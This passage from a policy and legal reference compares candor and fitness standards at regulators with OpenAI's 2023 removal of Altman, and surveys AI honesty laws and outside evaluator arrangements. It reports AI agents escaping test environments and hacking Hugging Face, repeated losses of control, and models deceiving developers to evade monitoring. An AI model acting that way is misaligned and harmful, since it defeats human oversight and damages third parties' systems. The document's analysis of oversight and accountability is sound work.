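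Neither system bans hearsay, or second-hand evidence. The Upper Tribunal's rules are flexible. In *Fenech and Dunne v The FCA* (January 2026), it admitted a late statement as evidence of fact in the interests of justice, although the author's conflict of interest had ruled it out as an expert report. Deciding how much weight hearsay deserves is harder. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, English courts must consider whether the original speaker could have testified, whether the information passed through several people, and whether anyone involved had a motive to misrepresent it.

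Sutskever's memo would be weak on all three. Kwon and Brad Lightcap were available, the claim about Y Combinator had passed through at least two people, and Altman had recently reduced Sutskever's role. The screenshots would carry more weight, because they show messages written at the time and Murati could explain them under oath.

American agencies can use hearsay too. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed written medical reports to support a decision against a man claiming disability benefits, partly because he had not used his right to call the doctors for questioning. That reasoning would not help OpenAI's directors, because Altman had no opportunity to question anyone.

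### The FCC's hearing

When the FCC suspects deception, it normally names candor as an issue and sends the case to an agency judge. The applicant or license holder can testify, call witnesses and challenge the other side's evidence. The FCC then reviews the judge's decision, and the loser can go to a federal appeals court. That court mainly asks whether substantial evidence supports the agency's findings, and it usually accepts the judge's view of who was telling the truth. The British tribunal, by contrast, would rehear the case.

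The FCC can skip the formal charge, as it did with Ochoa, when a case meets three conditions that the court in her case took from *RKO*. The misconduct must have happened directly before the agency and been too blatant to deny, the person must have known that their conduct was in question, and they must have had a chance to speak in their own defense. Her case met all three because the judge had called an extra session about the contradiction and questioned her himself.

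She had also accused the witnesses against her of bias. The court said this was irrelevant because she had admitted giving them the impression they described. Altman has made no comparable admission, so the commercial interests of Murati, Sutskever and Zilis would matter much more.

### How the board's process compares

| Step | FCA | FCC | OpenAI's board in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Warning notice with reasons | Named issue, or actual notice | The conclusion, without examples |
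| Access to evidence | Evidence for the case and some against it | Evidence presented at the hearing | None |
| Chance to answer | Written and oral, then a tribunal hearing | Testimony and rebuttal | None before the decision |
| Who decides | A committee separate from the investigators, then a tribunal | A judge within the agency, then the FCC | Four directors, including Sutskever |
| Standard of proof | Balance of probabilities | Usually the same | None beyond loss of confidence |
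| Reasons | Full written reasons | Full written reasons | A short public statement |
| Appeal | Tribunal, then the Court of Appeal | Federal appeals court | None |

The board's process was weakest on notice. According to Lopatto and Field, Altman testified that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and would not explain further. He warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and they told him it was too late to stop. He could not have produced a lawyer's email about the DSB, or a board paper about the Startup Fund, because he did not know anyone had raised those subjects.

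The other big difference is that Sutskever brought the complaint, gathered the evidence and then voted on it. The FCA separates its investigators from the committee that decides, because people who have built a case find it hard to judge it fairly. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, testified that the board had not followed a process "that could be trusted", according to Robertson and colleagues.

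Some of these comparisons are unfair to the directors. An employer does not have to act like a court, and the bylaws let them dismiss Altman without warning. They also had more evidence than a memo. Toner testified that two members of Altman's management team had raised concerns with the board, and the directors knew for themselves what he had told them about ChatGPT. Sutskever's fear that Altman would make the discussions "disappear" was a real reason for secrecy at the start, and regulators often begin investigations in secret too.

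But the directors did not have to keep the process secret until the end. They could have collected the evidence quietly, then suspended Altman, told him the main accusations and asked a law firm to interview Kwon. That might have taken a few weeks and would have left them with a decision they could explain to the staff.

The WilmerHale review supplied some of what was missing, but it came after Altman's reinstatement, and OpenAI published only a summary. Zilis complained at the trial that WilmerHale had not told the public what really happened.

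### Why neither verdict settles fitness

WilmerHale's conclusion that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" is a judgment about whether his employer had to dismiss him. A board can keep a chief executive who misled it, perhaps because the deception was minor or because losing the executive would do more damage. A regulator that found the same deception would ask whether the public could rely on the executive's future reports, and would give little or no weight to the company's need for the executive.

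The summary does not explain what would have made removal mandatory. If the threshold was fraud, the finding is consistent with several serious lapses of candor, but if it was any deliberate deception of the directors, the finding comes close to clearing him.

Fitness also depends on how the person behaved afterward. Lewis Silkin's *Upper Tribunal upholds ban from financial services industry senior management roles* (2025) notes that the decision to ban someone depends partly on whether they have reflected on their conduct and shown genuine remorse. WilmerHale finished its review in March 2024, so it could not consider Altman's later dealings with his directors. A regulator deciding today would want to hear from those directors. At the trial he said, "I feel badly for the misunderstandings," which is generous if the accusations are false but evasive if they are true.

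The old board's loss of confidence does not prove Altman unfit either, because a sincere belief can be wrong, as the FCA's apparently was in *Seiler*. Altman also questions the board's sincerity. The Daily Journal reported that he doubted a lack of candor was the full reason for his removal, because "they asked me to come back the next morning." This is weak evidence of a hidden motive, because the company was in crisis by then, and directors who still distrusted him might have wanted him back to prevent its collapse.

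### The case for opening an inquiry

A regulator needs much less evidence to investigate than to ban someone. In Staley's case, it was enough that the emails seemed to contradict the letter. The evidence against Altman includes a senior executive's sworn testimony that he made a specific false statement about a safety check. She checked his statement at the time, supplied screenshots and named the lawyer who could confirm or contradict her.

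Former directors have made similar complaints from first-hand knowledge. Toner said on a podcast that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events and in some cases lied outright to the board, Fortune (2024) reported. Zilis supported her account concerning ChatGPT, and McCauley described a broader loss of trust. Each accusation has an innocent explanation, but a supervisor that heard all of them would be negligent not to ask for the documents.

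An inquiry is more urgent because a safety review protects nobody if a chief executive can avoid it by misreporting legal advice. An inquiry would also take little work, since a regulator could answer most of the open questions by demanding Kwon's messages, the DSB's records and the board's minutes. It might also help Altman, who has had to answer a general charge of dishonesty without any official finding on the details.

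### The case that the accusations would fail

Altman's lawyers could accept much of the testimony and still argue that it does not prove a lack of candor toward a supervisor. Murati was an employee, and the model went through review. She described two accounts that did not match, and presented her criticism as a complaint about management. No witness has publicly identified a moment when Altman knew the lawyers' advice and chose to misstate it.

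Altman's defenders could argue that no rule required notice to the board before ChatGPT's release, that two other directors worked at the company, and that OpenAI released the product as a free research preview. They could also say that Altman gained nothing from the Startup Fund. Toner learned second-hand what Altman had told other directors about her, and Sutskever admits that he himself supported her removal at one point. The accusation about safety processes is too vague to answer until someone produces what Altman told the board and compares it with the approval records.

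A tribunal would also be wary of a pattern that rested largely on Murati's evidence, or on witnesses with links to OpenAI's competitors. *Seiler* shows how badly a case can go when the regulator relies on people who had only a minor part in the events. Kwon was central to the DSB accusation, so a regulator that brought the case without calling him would probably lose on that point.

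## What AI companies must already tell governments truthfully

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, no American statute dealt specifically with what a frontier developer says about the dangers of its models. California now has such a statute, New York has one that takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union can fine AI companies that give it bad information. All three laws target companies. The American laws that can send an executive to prison, or bar one from running a public company, are older and not specific to AI.

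| Law | Who must comply | State of mind | Maximum penalty | Can it bar a person from office? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | No intent needed, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, for large developers only | No |
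| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose models | Intent or negligence | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| US false-statements statute | Anyone dealing with the federal government | Knowing and willful | Usually five years in prison, plus a fine | No |
| US officer and director bars | People who commit securities fraud | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness | A lifetime bar, apart from any fine | Yes, at public companies |

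### What California forbids developers to say

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) called it the nation's first frontier AI safety law. The law covers anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

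The central honesty rule in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its own published safety framework. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain behavior by the model, such as helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or evading its developer's control.

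The rule applies to blog posts and interviews as well as official filings, and a company can break it without meaning to deceive anyone. A statement is exempt only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. If a chief executive sincerely but wrongly announces that a model cannot help anyone make a weapon, and nobody has tested it, the statement would probably not be exempt. This standard is close to the FCC's reasonable-basis clause for written statements and stricter than the British test of recklessness. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that lawmakers added the exemption by amendment and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million.

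Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also obey the rule, but only large developers can be fined under the act for breaking it. Even for a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

Separate provisions require developers to disclose certain risks and incidents. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

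The definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An unexpectedly strong result in a test of AI research, like the one imagined at the start of this reference, would not be an incident. It might belong in the quarterly summary, but only if the company had treated it as part of an assessment of catastrophic risk.

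SB 53 also gives directors a source of information other than the chief executive. A large developer must let employees who work on these risks report concerns anonymously, and must share each report at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except those the report accuses. Those employees can also go to the attorney general. If a chief executive lied to get a model past a review required by the company's published framework, an employee could tell the directors through the anonymous channel. OpenAI had no legal obligation to provide such a channel in 2023.

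### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment with the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's ban on misleading statements and its exemption almost word for word.

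New York's original RAISE Act barred developers from "knowingly" lying in the documents it required, or misleading readers on a material point through statements or omissions, according to the National Law Review. The amendment dropped the requirement of knowledge and extended the ban to statements made elsewhere, but it no longer mentions omissions. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

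Developers in New York will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, far sooner than in California. Large developers will also need a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, which makes the statement a little like a license. They must renew it every two years. A privately held developer has to list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The state can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in the statement, on top of other penalties.

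WOKO lost its radio license for hiding a shareholder with 24 percent of its stock. An AI company that hid a similar stake in New York would owe money, but the act gives the state no express power to reject the company's statement or stop its work because its managers had lied. The Department of Financial Services, which will run the system, already considers the character of the people in charge of the banks it licenses, but the legislature did not give it a fitness test for AI executives.

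On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The department has opened registration ahead of the January 1 deadline.

### Incomplete answers to the European Commission

The EU's rule is stricter about answers to a regulator's questions. *Article 101* of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". General-purpose models are broadly capable ones, such as those behind popular chatbots.

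A company could be fined for negligence if it sent the Commission a wrong test result because nobody had checked it, even if everyone involved was honest. The word "incomplete" also covers an accurate reply that leaves out the one bad result. These rules cover much of what candor requires, but they apply only after the company receives a request for information. A separate part of the act requires providers of the models that pose the greatest risks to report serious incidents without being asked.

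A fine of 3 percent of turnover exceeds €15 million once a company's annual turnover passes €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. The maximum fine is lower for misleading a national authority or one of the private bodies that certify AI systems. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, a copy of the act's penalty provisions, gives it as €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover for larger companies.

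Before fining a provider, the Commission must disclose its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but Article 101 gives it no power to remove the provider's chief executive.

The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

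### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The most prominent American case so far concerns one of those escapes. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked the platform for about two and a half days in July. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

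California claims in its lawsuit that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, when it had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping. The California Attorney General's Office made a similar charge when it announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), writing that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public".

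The complaint's other allegation is that OpenAI stonewalled the investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal inquiry in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). According to the complaint, the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents, and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

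*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported OpenAI's reply that it was working to address misaligned activity by its models, and that the case targeted a problem faced by "every major AI lab". No court has ruled on any of the allegations. A company can have lawful reasons to resist a subpoena, and openly refusing to answer is different from giving a false answer. The FCC can deny a license to an applicant that openly refuses to answer, but California has no license to withhold from OpenAI, so Bonta has to persuade a court to order the company to act.

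The front page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. A promise to contain experimental models could count as a statement about managing catastrophic risk under SB 53, but the unfair competition law covers misleading business statements without requiring proof that they concerned such a risk. It also allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the total could be large if a court counts each misled customer as a separate violation.

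The suit names OpenAI's foundation and its main company but no executives. It also lists 100 unnamed defendants, whom California procedure lets a plaintiff identify later. Bonta may bring other cases, since he said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

### Lying to the federal government

The main federal law against lying to officials, section 1001 of title 18 of the United States Code, applies to individuals. The law makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, even if the speaker is not under oath. If the chief executive of a frontier developer lied to a federal agency about a safety test, prosecutors could charge the executive personally.

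The statute also covers anyone who conceals a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device", but this part is narrower than it looks. David Safavian, a federal official, had asked his agency's ethics officers whether he could join a golf trip organized by the lobbyist Jack Abramoff. Prosecutors accused him of concealing facts about Abramoff's interest in the agency's business. In 2008 the federal appeals court in Washington threw out his convictions for concealment because he had no legal duty to volunteer those facts. (A second jury later convicted him of making false statements.)

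Silence is therefore a crime under section 1001 only if some other law required the person to speak. SB 53 and the RAISE Act create duties to tell state officials, but section 1001 covers federal matters. An executive who does not tell a federal agency about a dangerous test result may have committed no federal crime.

A conviction under section 1001 does not by itself bar anyone from running a company. A board would probably dismiss an imprisoned chief executive, but the statute leaves that decision to the directors.

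### Altman's answer to the Senate

In May 2023, Altman testified under oath before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee about regulating AI. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI". At the Musk trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo objected that Altman had not disclosed an indirect interest in OpenAI, held through another company in which he had invested.

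The only reply The Mendocino Voice reported was Altman's general defense of his honesty. When Molo asked about OpenAI's dealings with companies Altman had invested in, Altman said he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stepped aside from decisions where appropriate. Neither answer specifically addresses what he told the senators.

A reasonable defense is that owning part of a fund that owns part of a company is different from holding the company's shares, and many people would describe it as having no equity. By late 2023, OpenAI stated on its website that Altman's only interest was indirect, through a Y Combinator fund that had made a small investment. That makes it harder to argue that he was keeping the interest secret, although it does not show what the senators knew in May.

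American perjury law would probably protect such an answer. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully replied that his company once had one, but did not mention that he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, holding that a literally true answer is not perjury even if the witness meant it to mislead, and that it was the lawyer's job to ask a follow-up question.

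Under a candor test, that responsibility shifts from the questioner to the witness. The FCC expects an applicant to be "fully forthcoming" about relevant facts. By that standard, Altman probably should have mentioned his indirect stake, because Senator Kennedy was asking whether he stood to gain financially. But the stake was apparently small, and Altman was answering a casual question on live television, so an investigator would need much more evidence before calling the omission deliberate deception. It is also less serious than a false statement about a model's safety would have been.

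### Bars on unfit officers and directors

The SEC can ask a court to bar someone who has committed securities fraud from serving as an officer or director of a public company. The court must find that their conduct shows "unfitness" to serve. The standard for these bars was "substantial unfitness" until 2002, when Congress removed "substantial" after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

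When judges decide whether to bar someone from serving as an officer or director of a public company, they partly predict how that person will behave. In *SEC v. Patel* (1995), a federal appeals court in New York said relevant factors include how serious and deliberate the fraud was, what position the person held, whether they had done it before and whether they were likely to do it again. The court overturned a lifetime bar on a drug company's founder, who had no previous violations, because the trial judge had not properly explained why he was likely to reoffend.

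This is much narrower than a general candor test. The fraud has to involve securities, so a lie to the directors about a safety review would count only if it was also part of deceiving investors. Steve Easterbrook received his five-year bar on that basis, since the SEC said that what he hid from McDonald's had made the company's public statements misleading.

The bar also applies only to companies that file public reports with the SEC. Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos, accepted a ten-year bar in March 2018 to settle charges of defrauding investors, without admitting or denying them. Because Theranos was private, she could legally remain its chief executive, and she did so until June, when a criminal indictment against her became public. The head of a private AI company could also stay on after a bar, while the head of a listed one would have to step down.

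Going public also means making more statements to investors. The chief executive of a listed company must personally certify its quarterly and annual reports, and knowingly certifying a false one can be a crime. The chief executive must also certify having told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any fraud by managers with a significant role in financial controls. American law rarely gives chief executives a personal duty, enforced by a regulator, to inform directors. But this duty concerns the accounts and does not require them to tell directors that a model failed a safety test.

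Securities law can still apply to what AI companies say about safety. Google and Meta are already publicly traded. Anthropic has filed a registration statement, which a company needs before it sells shares to the public, and in the amended version of November 2026 it said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. When a company makes such a claim to safety researchers, there may be nobody outside the company with the power to act if it is wrong. But investors can sue over a materially false claim in a registration statement, both the company and the people who signed it. If the signers knew the claim was false, the SEC could seek to bar them from serving as officers or directors of public companies.

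Regulators can also remove someone from a single role. On August 7, 2018, Musk wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share and had "funding secured". The SEC sued him the following month, alleging that he had not agreed on the main terms of any such deal and knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that his statements were misleading. It asked the court to bar him from running any public company.

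Musk settled two days later without admitting or denying the allegations. He agreed to give up Tesla's chairmanship for at least three years but remained chief executive. He and Tesla each paid $20 million, and Tesla had to appoint two independent directors and oversee his public communications. A San Francisco jury later cleared him in an investor lawsuit over the same tweets.

The settlement removed Musk as chairman of the board that supervised him but let him stay on as chief executive, the job for which investors valued him most. Within months the SEC asked a judge to hold him in contempt over a tweet about car production, and the two sides agreed on a clearer list of subjects he needed a lawyer's approval to write about.

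OpenAI has a similar overlap of roles. According to The Mendocino Voice, Molo pointed out that Altman is chief executive of both the foundation and the company it oversees, and asked whether he could fire himself. Altman eventually answered, "I have no present intent of doing so." A regulator that doubts an AI executive's candor could use a Musk-style remedy to separate those roles while letting the executive keep running the business.

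### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

The newest federal measures rely on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

On December 3 the White House set deadlines for some AI companies. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may have to start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

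Auditors could find problems that a chief executive has not reported, but they will depend on what staff show them. An SEC rule forbids officers and directors of listed companies from misleading the accountants who audit their financial statements, and the SEC can take action personally against those who do. The rule does not cover safety audits. An executive who hid a failed test from a safety auditor would violate the spirit of the Accord, but would face a legal penalty only if another law applied, such as section 1001 if the executive also lied to a federal official.

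Congress could create firmer duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which is law. Each would set up an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others.

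Under Schiff's proposal, the new regulator would be in much the same position as the FCC, because it would decide whether to approve a model partly on the developer's word. Government evaluators inside the companies would make the regulator less dependent on what executives chose to report. But the powers and liabilities Transformer described apply to models and the companies that develop them. If a chief executive lied to win approval for a model, the regulator could block it and prosecutors could charge the executive under section 1001, but the executive could otherwise stay in charge of the next model.

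## Whether disqualification for lack of candor suits AI leaders

Bank regulators decide who may run a bank, and at the largest banks they also station examiners on site. Dario Amodei adopted a version of the second practice in September 2026, citing banking as a precedent. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and said other frontier developers should do the same. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, which covers safety practices, incidents, models and how the company trains them. The pledge does not let anyone judge whether Amodei is fit to run the company. Neither do the three bills in Congress, which regulate models and developers.

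A government that wanted to judge the executives could follow the FCA and approve them before they take charge of a frontier developer, or follow the SEC and exclude people only after proving wrongdoing. Both approaches assume that running an AI company is enough like running a bank or a radio station for the same remedy to work.

### Where the comparison with banks holds

Outsiders who see only released models can reach the wrong conclusion even if nobody lies to them. Mowshowitz (2026) gives an example in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an issue of his AI newsletter. Someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including the unreleased models undermines that argument and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier pace.

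Some of those models may never be released. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed one, called Model 2, that the company had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Brinsa points out that staff can already be using a model to help build its successor while the public record covers only earlier generations. Supervisors who wait for product launches will therefore be late to examine these models.

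Power inside these companies also seems to rest with very few people. In the same month, Amodei and Sam Altman each promised outside evaluators deep access to their companies, though no law required it. A bank's chief executive has plenty of power too, but deposit insurance repays most customers when a bank fails, whereas no insurance fund covers the harm if a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

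Mistakes may also be hard to reverse. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded or undo what its agents did to another company's systems. And if AI is speeding up AI research, hiding a result for three months does more harm than it would in a slower industry.

These points make a good case that supervisors of AI companies need accurate reports. But they support using inspectors and protecting whistleblowers just as well as removing executives, so they don't show that removal is the best way to get those reports.

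### Where it breaks down

No American authority licenses frontier developers or approves their executives, so there is no license or approval to revoke. Disqualification doesn't require a license, though, because the SEC can bar executives who don't hold one. Under a licensing system, executives would have to apply for approval and show that they deserve it, whereas now the government has to find the deception and prove it.

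Deciding what a barred executive may no longer do is hard, because someone who can't be chief executive could stay on as controlling shareholder or as an adviser with a great deal of influence. Michael Rice's companies told the FCC he had no role at his radio stations while he was helping to run them, and Crispin Odey used his shares to remove the committee that was about to discipline him. A ban would have to cover specific powers, such as approving training runs and releases, deciding what to tell supervisors, and appointing the people who do those things.

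Founders are also difficult to replace. OpenAI's directors had to take Altman back within days. Employees couldn't force a regulator to resign, but they could follow a barred founder to another country, perhaps to a developer with weaker safety practices. An ordinary company with a good succession plan can survive losing its chief executive, and a regulator could reasonably ask a frontier developer to have such a plan. Even so, the difficulty of replacing founders favors narrow bans over broad ones. An executive barred from controlling safety reports might still be allowed to raise money and run the sales team.

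The possibility of political abuse worries me-too industries less than it should worry this one.

Governments rarely care enough about a company that sells close copies of existing drugs to want its chief executive gone, but they might care enough about a frontier AI developer. Officials who wanted more control over a developer, or resented its refusal to cooperate, could open a candor case and use the threat of disqualification to pressure it. For example, the FCC's pursuit of Edward Lamb over his politics began as a question about whether he had told the truth.

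Rivals also have reasons to seek an executive's disqualification. Elon Musk asked a court to remove Altman while running a competing company, and two of the main witnesses to Altman's alleged dishonesty now run competitors. Their evidence may be true, but a regulator that acted on every such complaint would soon favor the companies that complained most.

A general test of character, like the FCA's test of honesty and integrity, would be a poor choice for AI because it gives officials so much of an executive's conduct to search through. A safer test would be whether the executive knowingly misled a supervisor in a legally required report, on a subject the law named in advance. An independent tribunal would have to decide each case and publish as much of its reasoning as it could. Some of the evidence would still be secret, so people who already distrusted the government would have to accept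 part of the case without seeing the evidence for it.

### An estimate just under two

A candor test must also work even though nobody measures AI risk very well. Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research is a good case for checking whether a supervisor could tell a wrong number from a misleading one.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. To meet it, the company must observe or expect overall capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the work, not from extra computing power or other inputs.

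Anthropic's August report put the speed-up below twofold ("not yet by a factor of 2", in the public wording quoted by Brinsa). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production systems. Anthropic also said it was less confident than before, because models scored too close to the top of its tests for the tests to measure further improvement.

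METR reviewed the report in November and thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Brinsa, METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was literally true of 1.97, but some of the statements for which RKO lost its Boston station were literally true too. Most people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably imagine a number noticeably below 2. They wouldn't guess that the company privately thought a number above 2 was plausible.

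There is a good case that this was an honest error, if it was an error at all. METR's main analysis estimated the later rate of progress at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Well-informed outsiders had also guessed low. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

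METR's headline figure of about two isn't a direct correction of Anthropic's figure. METR's figure describes October and concerns well-specified tasks. Anthropic's August report covered the period to July 15, and the threshold refers to capabilities overall. An executive who was right in July could therefore have looked wrong by November.

Two facts count against Anthropic. In May, METR had criticized the company's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it, so by August Anthropic knew that its main outside reviewer cared about this number. The company had also just changed the threshold, and the table of contents of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists a section on the updated version. The change may have been a sensible response to METR's criticism, but an investigator should ask who proposed the new wording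 and what estimates they had seen by then.

According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, the company's position was that AI was accelerating its work by an amount that was difficult to pin down. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the company had already crossed it.

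To find out whether anyone meant to mislead, an investigator would need records that only Anthropic has:

- the estimates that staff had made by mid-August, with dates, and the names of the people who saw them
- earlier drafts of the public sentence, and any comments explaining why it changed
- internal discussion of what the company would have to do, or stop doing, if it crossed the threshold
- past forecasts of the same kind, since honest errors should sometimes make the company look worse than it is

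The sentence was a fair summary if the drafts went from "roughly two" to "not yet by a factor of 2" because a researcher found a mistake in the calculation, but misleading if someone changed the wording to avoid the consequences of the threshold, even though the underlying number was the same.

On the public evidence, the estimate may have been too low, and the public wording was more confident than the private wording. This is reason to criticize the report, but it does not come close to showing that an executive knew of a higher figure and hid it. Anthropic also gave METR the data METR used to calculate 1.97. A candor test that removed people over this would mostly lead executives to stop publishing estimates.

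### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Disqualification comes after an executive has made a false report. An evaluator already working on site at the company might notice the underlying problem before then, or discourage the executive from hiding it.

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to close the gap between what it and evaluators understood about its systems. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

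These terms are better than those for the November assessment, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. That assessment drew on access from August 12 to October 29. METR said the heavy redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", and McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. It is too early to know whether the narrower categories for redaction will make much difference, because information about how a company builds its models can cover a lot of what an evaluator would want to publish.

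Gyges, writing before the six evaluators started work, argued that METR could not meaningfully check Anthropic. He thought METR had too few staff and was too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research center that hosts some of them. METR may be able to address the complaint about staffing, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*.

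Gyges is right about authority. A bank can't dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their questions. Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR. That would look terrible, but no law requires the company to host evaluators. The comparison with banking will be fair only when someone outside the company decides whether the evaluators stay.

### The narrower arrangement at OpenAI

Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behavior; and Goodfire, which analyzes what happens inside models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the program as much more restrictive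 than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

A broken promise counts as a false statement of fact only if the person who made it never meant to keep it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors, but thought it appeared to be retreating from its pledge. OpenAI could still keep the pledge, because it and Transluce intend to follow their six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

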